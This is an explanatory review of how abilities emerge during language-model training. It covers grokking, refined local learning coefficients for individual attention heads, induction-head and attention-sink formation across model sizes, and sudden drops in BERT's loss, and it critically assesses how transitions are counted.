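### Changes that shrink the delay

The stabilised version of modular addition in the table shows that the number of states depends on the training set-up. Hu and colleagues kept the same task but restored layer normalisation, which rescales activity inside the network and which Nanda and colleagues had left out, and cut the batch size from 2,048 to 256. The network converged about 30 times faster, and the gap between memorisation and generalisation became much smaller. All runs now followed one path through three states, half as many as before,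 with memorisation in the first and generalisation in the last.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already removed grokking from tasks of this kind and produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules. They attribute grokking to how training and test loss depend on the size of the weights. Plotted against weight size, training loss is L-shaped and stays low once the weights are large enough, while test loss is U-shaped and is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training examples quickly but generalise much later, when its weights have shrunk into that range.

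Changing the optimiser can also shorten the delay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites work by Lee and others, who made grokking more than 50 times faster by amplifying the slowly varying part of the gradient. The paper also describes a method that made generalisation much faster by removing the part of the gradient that points along the current weights. A long plateau between two jumps therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

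### The search for grokking in language-model pretraining

Grokking is hard to define for language models. They see most of their training text about once, rather than fitting a small set of examples over thousands of passes, and their benchmark questions differ in form from their training text.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, adapted the definition and applied it to ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a seven-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends a token through only a few of its specialised blocks. They counted a piece of training text as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value. They counted a benchmark question as learned once the model answered it correctly at nearly every later checkpoint. Because the raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly,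 they briefly fine-tuned each one before testing it.

Li and colleagues examined 10,000 training samples in each of four subject areas. Different groups of samples stabilised at different times, for example at 125,000, 245,000, 490,000 and 615,000 steps, so there was no single moment of memorisation followed by a single moment of generalisation. They then paired these groups with benchmark questions on similar subjects. In the four mathematics pairs they display, accuracy on the questions rose sharply after the loss on the training text had flattened, and the delay was longer for texts memorised later. They call this local grokking.

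The evidence that different data settle at different times is stronger than the evidence for sudden jumps. Li and colleagues grouped questions by the checkpoint at which the model began answering them consistently, so each group's average was bound to rise around then. This method also means that ten checkpoints can yield at most ten groups per subject. Similarity between a training text and a question does not show that memorising the text led to the correct answer.

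They also looked inside the model and found that, after memorisation, texts from the same subject area took increasingly similar routes through the experts. A comparison of mathematics with code showed no consistent trend. Two measures of these routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 or more in absolute value, while the correlations for training loss were far less consistent. But each correlation uses at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily over so few points will correlate strongly.

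*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) describes a more controlled test on models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters. The researchers used five grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. They split the examples by the models' exposure during training, with one set standing in for training examples and the other for unseen ones. For each phenomenon, accuracy rose first on the training set and later on the unseen set. One training run could therefore contain up to five such delays, and testing more phenomena could reveal more.

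## A two-layer language model measured one attention head at a time

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of a two-layer language model into five stages, LM1 to LM5, by cutting the LLC curve of the whole network at about 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,500 steps. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) drew a separate curve for each attention head in the same training run and found changes that the single curve did not show. But several heads can respond to the same change, so the curves together can have many more turning points than there are changes.

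### The refined LLC

The LLC, written λ, measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameter settings shrinks as the permitted rise in loss, ε, gets smaller. When ε is small, halving it divides this volume by roughly 2^λ.

The refined LLC applies the same definition to one part of the network. Wang and colleagues split the parameters into v, the weights of a chosen component, and u, all the others. They hold u at its value in the checkpoint and let only v vary:

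λ(V, q′) = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε → 0,

where V is the component and vol(ε) is the volume of nearby settings of v that keep the loss within ε of its current value. The symbol q′ stands for the text on which they compute the loss. With ordinary training text, the result measures how much information the head's weights hold about that text in general. With computer code, it measures how much they hold about code. If every weight varies and the text is the training text, the formula gives the ordinary LLC.

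Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a transformer. Wang and colleagues instead make many small random changes to the head's weights, favouring changes that keep the loss low, and multiply the average rise in loss by 30. If the changes raise the loss by 0.8 on average, the estimate is 24.

The theory behind this estimate assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee that the values are accurate, but they have reason to believe that the estimates rank heads correctly against each other. Identifying a turning point also requires the estimates to rank neighbouring checkpoints correctly for a single head.

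### Sixteen heads in four groups

The model has about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, without the blocks that usually follow the heads. To find out what each head does, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average value and examined the 1,000 predictions, out of 100,000, that suffered most. They sorted the 16 heads into four groups:

- Two previous-token heads in the first layer attend to the token just before the current one.
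- One current-token head in the first layer attends almost entirely to the current token. Its purpose is still unclear.
- Two induction heads in the second layer continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text.
- Eleven multigram heads, five in the first layer and six in the second, memorise common sequences of tokens, called multigrams. These can have gaps, as in "prevent … from". Three of the eleven specialise in matching brackets, quotation marks or pairs such as "neither … nor".

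The heads' curves started out similar, then diverged, though heads of the same type followed similar paths. By the end of training, heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction, had lower refined LLCs than heads that had memorised many sequences.

### How the multigram circuit came to light

One layer of attention heads can learn simple multigrams, but closing nested brackets in the right order may require heads in both layers to work together. Wang and colleagues suspected that the two-layer model would lose some simple multigrams as it learned to close nested brackets, so they trained a one-layer transformer and measured each head's refined LLC against the one-layer model's predictions instead of real text. This shows how much information a head holds about patterns simple enough for one layer to learn.

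Early in training, these curves resembled the curves for ordinary text. From around LM3, they fell relative to the ordinary-text curves in every head. The fall made sense for heads taking on new roles, such as the induction heads. It was more surprising in the first layer's multigram heads, which kept predicting multigrams throughout training.

One of these is head 0:7. The first number gives the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero. At 8,500 steps this head completed words such as "transactions" and "Fitzgerald". By the end of training it no longer did this and instead helped close brackets, as did head 1:5 in the second layer. Other multigrams moved between layers. Head 0:0 predicted the last word of "years ago" at 8,500 steps, but head 1:0 had taken over by the end.

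To test whether the layers worked together, Wang and colleagues removed only the contribution of the first-layer multigram heads to head 1:5. This raised the loss on nested brackets from the point in training when the curves had suggested a change of role. For brackets that were not nested, the effect was small by the end of training. A separate score measured how strongly second-layer heads read the output of first-layer heads. Between multigram heads, it fell during LM2 and began to rise during LM4, at the same time for all five in the first layer.

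The induction heads also develop during LM4, so two circuits grow within one stage of the whole network. The intervention on head 1:5 is stronger evidence for this than the curves alone, because it tests whether the second layer depends on the first.

### Turning points and stage boundaries

Wang and colleagues report that a head's refined LLC generally rises while the head specialises quickly and falls while it refines what it has learned. They also give the timing of several changes, but they do not report how many turning points the 16 curves contain.

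| Change | Timing relative to the whole-network stages |
|---|---|
| Refined LLCs of the multigram heads begin to fall | After LM2 |
| First-layer multigram heads begin to lose simple patterns | During LM3 |
| Second-layer heads begin to lose simple patterns | During LM5 |
| Head 1:7 peaks on code | Several thousand steps before head 1:6 |
| Head 1:6 peaks on code | Several thousand steps after head 1:7 |
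| Both induction heads, varied together, peak on code | When in-context learning stops improving quickly, around the end of LM4 |

The first and last changes fit the whole-network boundaries reasonably well. The second-layer heads begin to lose simple patterns partway through a stage. At least one of the induction heads' separate peaks probably also falls within a stage, because the boundaries on either side of LM4 are 9,000 steps apart.

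Wang and colleagues checked the time gap between the two induction heads with a measure of in-context learning, which compares the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. When they disabled either head, 1:6 or 1:7, the remaining improvement coincided with the other head's peak, so the heads formed at different times. But when they varied the weights of both heads together, the curve had one main turning point. The formation of the induction heads therefore counts as two events if each head is treated as a separate component, but as one if the pair is treated as a single component.

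The number of peaks also depends on the method of measurement. Wang and colleagues tried the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all the weights of a component. For head 1:6, they could not tell whether a second peak was a real turning point, the end of a plateau or noise. They also disabled heads by setting the output to zero, replacing it with its average, or swapping in the output from another text. Head 1:3 had a peak at the boundary between LM2 and LM3 only when its output was set to zero.

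### Repeated events and hidden events

If all 16 heads had a turning point at each of the four whole-network boundaries, there would be 64 turning points in total. All of them might be real, but they would reflect only four events. Measuring each head on a second kind of text could double the total without adding any events.

Wang and colleagues' whole-network curves show how similar such repeated measurements can be. They computed the LLC on 13 kinds of text, including children's stories, physics abstracts, French and Python code. Except for the programming languages, the curves looked like copies of the original shifted up or down. LM3 is the stage in which the whole-network LLC falls. On some texts this fall flattened out, and on others it came about 500 to 1,000 steps earlier. Wang and colleagues think this is probably due less to the texts than to their having raised the multiplier,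 one of the estimation settings, from 23 to 30. If so, a small change in settings can move a stage boundary or remove the fall that defines it.

A larger count can also come from events that the whole-network curve hides because other changes cancel them out, even if the events are not small. Wang and colleagues trained three more copies of the model with different random seeds. In some runs, the whole-network LLC never fell in the middle of training, so there was no LM3. But the refined LLCs of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2 in every run. In the runs without LM3, increases elsewhere in the network probably outweighed this fall.

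The number of repeated turning points also varies between runs. Two of the four runs developed two previous-token heads and two induction heads, and the other two developed one of each. Counting by head could give two induction-head peaks in one run and one in another, although both models learned induction.

### Why the curves are not independent

Heads in the same network affect each other's curves. For example, an induction head uses information from a previous-token head, so a change in the previous-token head can make the loss more or less sensitive to the induction head's weights. The refined LLC is computed with the other heads fixed at their current values, so the induction head's curve could turn when the previous-token head changes, even if the induction head's own weights stay the same.

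A small calculation shows how this can inflate a count. Suppose the loss depends on a weight x in one head and a weight y in another through (x + y)², and both weights are zero. With y fixed, halving ε shrinks the permitted range of x by a factor of √2, so the refined LLC of the first head is 1/2. By symmetry, the second head's is also 1/2. The LLC of the pair is still only 1/2, because a change in one weight can compensate for a change in the other. Adding the two heads' values gives 1, which counts the same constraint twice.

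Separate curves can also miss effects that appear only when weights change together. If the loss is x²y² and the weights x and y are both zero, changing either one alone has no effect, so both refined LLCs are 0. Changing both at once raises the loss, and the LLC of the pair is 1/2. Measuring heads one at a time can therefore overcount or undercount events.

Grouping heads with similar curves is one way to avoid repeated counting. Wang and colleagues applied four clustering methods to the curves for ordinary text and code, and the methods mostly agreed. They chose the number of clusters by eye, using three or four for the first layer and two or four for the second. This reduces the 16 heads to five groups at the coarser setting and eight at the finer one.

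With the main clustering method, three standard scores of cluster quality gave different best numbers of clusters for the first layer (two, four and five). Wang and colleagues say the scores did not work well, probably because each layer has only eight curves.

Clustering can also merge separate events. The main method put both induction heads in the same group when it divided the second layer into two, three or four clusters, and separated them at five, although the heads formed thousands of steps apart. The methods compare curves over all of training, so they can group two heads even if one important change happened at a different time in each. A cluster also doesn't necessarily correspond to one transition, because the average curve of its heads may have several turning points or none.

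Clusters fitted to the first run mostly carried over to the other three, with a few errors, such as a previous-token head that landed in the group for current-token heads. Wang and colleagues also compared refined LLCs on code and ordinary text in Pythia-70M, a larger language model with 70 million parameters, and were able to pick out its only previous-token head and most of its induction heads. They did not use refined LLCs to count that model's transitions.

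### Measurements for each head and each kind of token

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used a finer measure called a susceptibility, which describes how one component affects the prediction of one token in a particular context. The calculation again makes small random changes to the component's weights. For each change, it compares the rise in overall loss with the change in the token's loss relative to the average:

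susceptibility = −Cov(overall loss − starting loss, token loss − overall loss).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If changes that damage the model overall do even more damage to the prediction of "cat", the susceptibility is negative, and the head appears to help predict "cat". A positive value suggests the head works against that prediction. Apart from a constant factor, the susceptibility approximates how fast a component's refined LLC would change if the token became slightly more common in that context.

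Baker and colleagues used about 164,000 tokens from 160 texts. One value per token for each of 16 heads would give about 2.6 million values at a single checkpoint.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, applied susceptibilities to the same 3-million-parameter model. They sorted tokens into eight patterns, including the starts of words, numbers, spaces and repeated sequences. Averaging over each pattern gives 128 curves, one for each combination of head and pattern. They also mapped the tokens at four checkpoints, placing tokens near each other when the 16 heads responded to them similarly.

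The maps also showed a structure that Hoogland and colleagues' account of the five stages does not include. Spaces and line breaks that followed other spaces moved away from the main body of tokens, and by the end of training they formed a protrusion called the spacing fin. On average, tokens farther along the fin had more spaces before them, which suggests that the model had learned to count spaces. Nobody has yet fully explained how it does this, and the ability may be spread over many heads.

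The average susceptibilities for spacing tokens began to fall around step 1,000, close to the first stage boundary. A separate cluster was visible by step 9,000. One end of it had joined the main body by step 17,500, and the other end had joined by the end of training. Four maps are too few to show whether these changes were abrupt. The curves for repeated sequences rose slowly from around step 2,000, well inside LM2, and quickly from shortly before step 10,000. Dating induction by the first sign of change would therefore place it thousands of steps earlier than dating it by the steepest rise.

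*Embryology of a Language Model* also gives a direct indication of how much the measurements overlap. The best single combination of heads explained 98.8 per cent of the variation between tokens at step 900 and 95.2 per cent at the end. In this combination, all the heads tend to help or hinder a prediction together, so one number captures most of the information in the 16. These figures describe variation between tokens at a single checkpoint, and curves over time could overlap more or less.

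The second-best combination reflects the induction circuit, and its share of the variation among repeated sequences rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Averaging the heads could therefore miss the formation of the best-known circuit in the model, although treating every head as independent would produce redundant measurements.

Changing the training data also tests how separate the patterns are. *Patterning* (2026) compares the original model with six others trained on altered data. In one, which had a stunted spacing fin, the susceptibilities differed most from the original's for spacing tokens, as intended, but also differed somewhat for numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. Several of the models trained on data altered to affect induction reached similar susceptibilities for induction, but at different rates. A rule that requires a minimum slope could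 therefore count a transition in one model and miss it in another, even though both ended up with similar susceptibilities.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model. From 780,000 tokens in context, the researchers identified responses to hundreds of patterns, from sentence openings to mathematical notation and code. They found the same organisation in models of other sizes. If each response formed separately and quickly, there could be hundreds of transitions, but several responses might form together, and some might form gradually.

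## Induction-head formation in models of different sizes

Researchers have tracked the formation of induction heads in two-layer models and in models with up to 13 billion parameters, so they can check whether the number of stages or transitions found in a small model holds in a large one. The first study to do this found one abrupt change in each model. Later work found that several processes contribute to that change, and that a second change in attention happens separately.

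### How an induction circuit works

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text introduces Maria Petrova and later reaches the word "Maria" again, and suppose each name is a single token. To predict "Petrova", the model has to find the earlier "Maria" and copy the token after it. It does this in two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information forward. The position of "Petrova" now also holds the information that "Maria" came just before.
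2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Maria" searches for a position that carries this information. It finds "Petrova" and copies it to the output, which makes "Petrova" more probable as the next token.

A head chooses where to attend by comparing information at the current position with information at earlier ones. Without the first step, the position of "Petrova" would hold no information about "Maria", so an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form this circuit. Barez and colleagues describe the two kinds of head as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model. Presumably neither kind lowers the loss much without the other, and researchers often give this as the reason the ability appears suddenly.

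### One abrupt change per model

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed 34 transformers, each trained once. The transformers included small models with one to six layers and a series ranging from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The in-context learning score was again the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token.

In every model with more than one layer, this score rose abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the small models the rise came earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. The score went from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) to about 0.4, then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. The final score was nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13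 billion parameters.

In the same window, induction heads appeared and the loss curve had a bump, the only place where its slope did not steadily flatten. When Olsson and colleagues followed each model's loss on 10,000 separate tokens, the overall direction in which those losses changed also turned sharply. Ordinary one-layer models showed none of these changes.

Two experiments support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. In the first, the researchers altered the attention heads so that each position carried some information about the token before it without needing a previous-token head. One-layer models then went through the change too, and two-layer models went through it earlier. In the second, they removed heads from small attention-only models and found that nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run the removal experiment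 on the larger series.

The evidence that there was only one change is also weaker for the larger models. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so they had about 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens. They saved the larger models only each time the number of steps doubled. One checkpoint falls at 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so there is at most one between 2.5 and 5 billion, which is too few to distinguish several changes from one.

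Olsson and colleagues also suggest that the event may involve more than induction. Models might learn at this point how to make heads in different layers work together, in which case other mechanisms could form at the same time. Models can also keep changing after the score flattens. A six-layer model developed a head in the second half of training that was not an induction head, and removing it had an effect similar to reversing the early change. Olsson and colleagues could not explain this head.

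### Several processes behind the jump

Measures of internal structure can divide induction-head formation into stages. In the two-layer model from the previous section, Hoogland and colleagues report that previous-token heads form largely in stage LM3 and induction heads in LM4, although the process looks like one event in the in-context learning score.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model on an artificial task. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of the first two. The model had to give that image's label. Labels were random in every sequence, so the model could not memorise them.

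The loss first plateaued with the model right half the time, because it had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not which one was correct. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent. All eight heads in the second layer came to behave at least somewhat like induction heads, but at different times and to different degrees. The strongest head emerged first and could reach 98 per cent accuracy alone. The other seven could also reach about 98 per cent without it. Counting each head's emergence separately could therefore give up to eight events instead of one.

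Singh and colleagues also asked which parts of the computation made the jump sudden. They fixed some parts at their finished form from the start of training and let the model learn the rest, a method they call clamping. When the model had to learn only how to copy the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau. When it had to learn only how to match the current image with the earlier one, the curve was also nearly smooth. But when it had to learn both, there was still a sudden drop. They concluded that three parts interact:

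- **The first layer** attends to the previous token and copies its information forward.
- **Matching** in the second layer finds the right earlier position.
- **Copying** in the second layer moves the label from that position to the output.

In a simplified model, smooth processes can produce a jump. Suppose a circuit has three parts, each with strength s, and its output is the product of their strengths. If the target output is 1, the squared error is (1 − s³)². When each part has reached a tenth of its full strength, the error has fallen by only 0.2 per cent. At half strength it has fallen by 23 per cent, and at nine tenths by 93 per cent. Each part also strengthens slowly while the others are weak, because changing it has little effect on the output. Multiplication between layers also produces the plateaus in deep linear networks.

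Each of the three parts can develop smoothly, and the sudden drop comes from their combination, so they do not count as three transitions. Adding more kinds of character to the training data slowed the matching part, while adding more labels slowed the copying part. Either change delayed the drop, and the delay would look the same on the loss curve.

### What determines when the heads form

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not universal. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the moment of formation depends on the batch size B, the number of sequences in each training step, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. Their equation is

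steps ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Each step processes B × C tokens, so the equivalent equation for tokens is

tokens ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads form after about 23 per cent fewer steps but 55 per cent more tokens. Doubling the context size cuts the steps by about 35 per cent and raises the tokens by 30 per cent. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the equation gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. For the Pythia models, which use batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Whether the heads form earlier or later can therefore depend on whether one counts steps or tokens.

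Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to 35 models. They trained 29 of these themselves, with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters, and added six Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion. For each model, they took the head that best attended to the correct earlier position in a repeated random sequence. They fitted three straight segments to that head's score over training, and defined the first bend as the moment of formation. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens at formation had a correlation of 0.986, partly because the number of tokens includes batch and context size by definition. In a harder test, which predicted the number of steps for models left out of the fit, the equation explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation.

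Model size had no significant effect on how many steps the models took to form induction heads. When the researchers added size to the equation, its estimated exponent was −0.003, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.125. This rules out a strong effect of size in this range but not a modest one, since a model 100 times larger could take from 0.55 to 1.8 times as many steps to form its heads. All the models above 350 million parameters also used the same batch size and context size.

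This helps to explain why Olsson and colleagues saw the change at similar times in models of such different sizes. Their models all had the same context size and, early in training, about the same number of tokens per step. But for their small models, which processed about a million tokens per step in sequences of 8,192, the equation predicts formation at about 0.4 billion tokens, while the observed range was 1 to 3 billion. Those sequences were four times longer than any used in the fit, and the equation does not account for the slow rise in the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues also suspect that very long contexts can delay formation, because the head has more positions to search.

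Repetition in the data affects whether induction heads form and how quickly they strengthen. When the researchers varied the share of sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens, the time at which induction heads began to form did not change significantly, but they strengthened faster with more repetition. No induction heads formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, which rarely contain a repeated pair.

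They then trained 60 models on artificial text to separate the frequency of repetition, which is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence, from its reliability, which is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. For example, if "Petrova" followed "Maria" earlier in the text, induction predicts "Petrova" after the next "Maria", which is correct only if the surname is the same. When a tenth of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if reliability was at least 0.3. When reliability was 0.1, they never formed, however many tokens were repeats.

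The choice of score can also change the number of transitions counted from one to zero. In a model trained with batches of 512, the average rank of the correct token among all possible predictions improved abruptly, but judging by its accuracy at completing repeated pairs, the model seemed to have failed to learn the task. It ranked the correct token much higher than before, but usually not first.

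### Attention sinks form on a different schedule

Many attention heads in trained language models direct most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call these heads attention sinks. Sinks and induction heads both appear during pretraining, but this alone does not show that they are parts of one general emergence of attention patterns.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared the formation of induction heads and attention sinks in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: the ordinary transformers Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. At ten checkpoints per model, Xu divided each head's attention to a target position by its attention to other positions. Xu counted a head as an induction head if this ratio was at least 50, and as a sink if it was at least 30. The checkpoints were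 far apart, so each milestone can only be placed within a range.

| Milestone, in billions of tokens | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three induction heads | 1.1 to 6.3 | 10 to 23 | by 20 |
| At least 10 per cent of heads are sinks | 1.1 to 6.3 | 117 to 264 | 20 to 41 |
| At least half of heads are sinks | 80 to 300 | 117 to 264 | 104 to 419 |

The clearest evidence that induction heads and sinks form separately comes from OLMo 1B, which had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but only 7 per cent of its heads were sinks at 117 billion. In Pythia 1B, the first sinks and the first strong induction heads appeared between the same two checkpoints, so their order is unknown. Xu reports a 21-fold gap in tokens for OLMoE, but this is the gap between the first few induction heads and the point at which half of all heads were sinks. Induction heads were already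 present at the first available checkpoint, and the share of sinks had already passed 10 per cent at 41 billion tokens, about twice the number of tokens at that first checkpoint.

The sinks also spread at different rates. In OLMo 1B, their share jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between adjacent checkpoints, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition, while in the other two models it rose more gradually. The two OLMo checkpoints were 147 billion tokens apart, almost 60 times the window that Olsson and colleagues identified for induction heads, so the rise could have been gradual by that standard. However, wide checkpoint spacing does not fully explain the contrast with OLMoE. The share in OLMo rose by 63 percentage points while the number of tokens grew by a factor of 2.3, but in OLMoE it rose by at most 32 points while the number of tokens grew by a factor of 2.5. Xu attributes the difference to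 architecture, but with one training run per model, chance or other differences in training could also have contributed.

Counting each layer separately would divide sink formation further. In all three models, no head in the first two layers became a sink at any checkpoint. Sinks appeared first in the middle layers. At 117 billion tokens, nine of the 16 heads in OLMo's fifth layer were sinks, but none in its third layer were. OLMoE's third layer had no sinks until about 2.5 trillion tokens, almost halfway through training.

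### How many heads form, and how close together

Across the sizes tested, the overall measures show one early change linked to induction, and its timing depends far more on batch and context size than on the number of parameters. The number of induction heads involved in this change is much less certain. In Pythia 1B, Xu's final induction circuit contains three of the model's 128 heads. Xu found 33 in the finished model when counting every head whose attention ratio exceeded about 2, the 99th percentile for randomly chosen positions.

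The set of induction heads also changes during training. In each of the three models, comparing the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the last shows that about a third of the heads in either group were in both. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from ratios of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end of training. In Pythia 1B, a head outside the early group reached a ratio of 113. Some early heads became attention sinks and stopped contributing to induction. Others began to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing them still damaged induction even though they no longer qualified as induction heads. Attention sinks, by contrast, remained sinks once they had formed.

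It is also unclear how far apart the heads form. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B both process about 2.1 million tokens per step, yet OLMo took longer to reach three strong induction heads. When the first head starts to strengthen may therefore be more predictable than when others join it. The estimated formation time of a single head also depends on the measure. For the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B, Xu tracked the participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions in which the head's output varies. This ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens, while the head took at least twice as many tokens to pass the threshold for induction. But the ratio also rises in heads that become sinks, so a rise indicates that a head is specialising but not which type it will become.

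Existing studies of larger models cannot fill this gap. Aoyama and colleagues followed only the best head in each model, and their fitting method assigned each model a single formation time. Determining when every head formed would require closely spaced checkpoints from the first few billion tokens of training, and they found only one public family of models, Pythia, with checkpoints early enough to study induction-head formation.

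## Transitions hidden in a smooth loss: grammar tests, single tokens and weight directions

The formation of induction heads leaves a bump in the overall loss, but few other changes do. To find the others, researchers split the loss or the test score into parts, such as one grammatical rule, one token, or one direction in which the weights can move. They tend to report more transitions as the parts get smaller, but this also produces more curves in which random fluctuation can look like a transition.

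### Two breakthroughs in one drop of BERT's loss

BERT learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained three copies with different random seeds. In each copy, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

The researchers then tracked two other quantities. The first was syntactic attention structure, the tendency of attention heads to specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head may link "nests" to its adjective and another to its verb. For each kind of relation, Chen and colleagues picked the head whose attention best identified the related word, and scored how often these heads were right. The second was accuracy on BLiMP, which has 67 tests of 1,000 sentence pairs each.

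They dated a breakthrough by the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply:

break(f, Δ) = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

Here f is the score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. The first bracket is the gain just after t, and the second is the gain just before it. By this rule, the attention structure had its breakthrough first, as the loss began to drop steeply. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the grammar score had its breakthrough soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues call these two breakthroughs, both within one drop in the loss, the structure onset and the capabilities onset.

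The formula returns a point for any curve, even a straight line with a little noise, so it cannot show that a jump exists. Other checks support the two jumps, which appeared at similar times with all three seeds. The jumps remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, such as the relative probability of the grammatical sentence. They also remained when the researchers plotted the curves against how far the weights had moved instead of the number of steps, so a sudden lengthening of the optimiser's steps does not explain them. Chen and colleagues still caution that such breakthroughs might vanish with a different architecture or optimiser settings.

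### Suppressing the first breakthrough

The order of the two onsets suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure. But among 25 publicly released copies of BERT, those with stronger attention structure were no better at grammar. To test the link directly, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss that grew with the attention between grammatically related words.

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither onset was clearly visible, but a new break appeared in the loss at around 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop. The researchers attribute this break to an alternative strategy that relies less on nearby words and grammatical structure. After 100,000 steps, the model's average BLiMP accuracy was 67 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for ordinary BERT.

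Removing the penalty after 3,000 steps let the attention structure form, and it formed faster than in ordinary BERT. When the penalty stayed on until after the alternative strategy had appeared, the usual spike in attention structure never came. In these runs, the model could go through either transition, but the structure onset did not follow the alternative strategy. A list of every transition this kind of network can undergo would therefore be longer than the list for any single run.

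The suppressed model also learned to use context differently. Chen and colleagues hid one token in each of a set of short text segments and measured the probability that the model gave to the missing token. In ordinary BERT, performance jumped at about the same time for segments of every length. In the suppressed model, it jumped first for the longest segments, then for progressively shorter ones. The model's overall loss fell smoothly over the same period, so counting jumps by segment length gives several transitions where the loss shows none after the initial break.

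The contrast between the two models may be partly an artefact. Ordinary BERT made its jumps later in training, when the researchers saved checkpoints less often. They acknowledge that this could have made jumps in quick succession look simultaneous.

They connect the hidden sequence to Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum's 2022 conjecture that "phase transitions are everywhere". On this view, a smooth loss is the sum of many sudden changes, as it can be in a deep linear network. The suppressed model is one example of a smooth loss with jumps underneath. But studying a mechanism in smaller parts can also show gradual change in place of a jump, as it did when Singh and colleagues isolated single parts of the induction mechanism.

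### A change point for each grammar test

Average accuracy on the BLiMP grammar tests can hide changes in opposite directions. In ordinary BERT, accuracy on most kinds of test improved at the capabilities onset, but accuracy on some had fallen earlier, at the structure onset. Dating the change in each test separately avoids this problem.

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) did so for a 12-layer version of Meta's OPT that they trained on 100 million words. At each checkpoint, they compared how likely the model rated the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each of the 67 tests. They then sorted the tests by which kind of sentence the model rated more likely early and late in training, and used two methods to date each change.

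| Pattern | Tests | Mean change point, CUSUM | Mean change point, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct preference early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Wrong early, correct late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong preference early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The model never switched from a correct preference to a wrong one on any test. Manna and colleagues conclude that the model organises its grammar in a critical phase that culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000 of 30,800, and that many errors become fixed in this phase.

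Both methods give a change point for all 67 tests, but that is less informative than it sounds. The paper's version of CUSUM, the first method, splits the series of checkpoints at every possible place and picks the split with the largest difference between the average before and the average after. It therefore returns a change point even when the change is gradual. If the gap between the sentences widened in a straight line from 0 to 1, the two averages would differ by 0.5 at every split, and tiny fluctuations would determine which split it picked. Fluctuations matter most near the ends, where one of the averages covers only a few checkpoints.

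The individual dates fit this pattern. CUSUM places 18 of the 67 changes at step 350, one of the first checkpoints, and eight at step 28,000 or later. In the first group, 25 tests have a change point at step 6,350 or earlier, nine have one at step 20,000 or later, and none has one in between, so the group's mean of 7,351 does not describe a typical test. Only two of the 67 CUSUM dates lie between steps 5,000 and 7,000.

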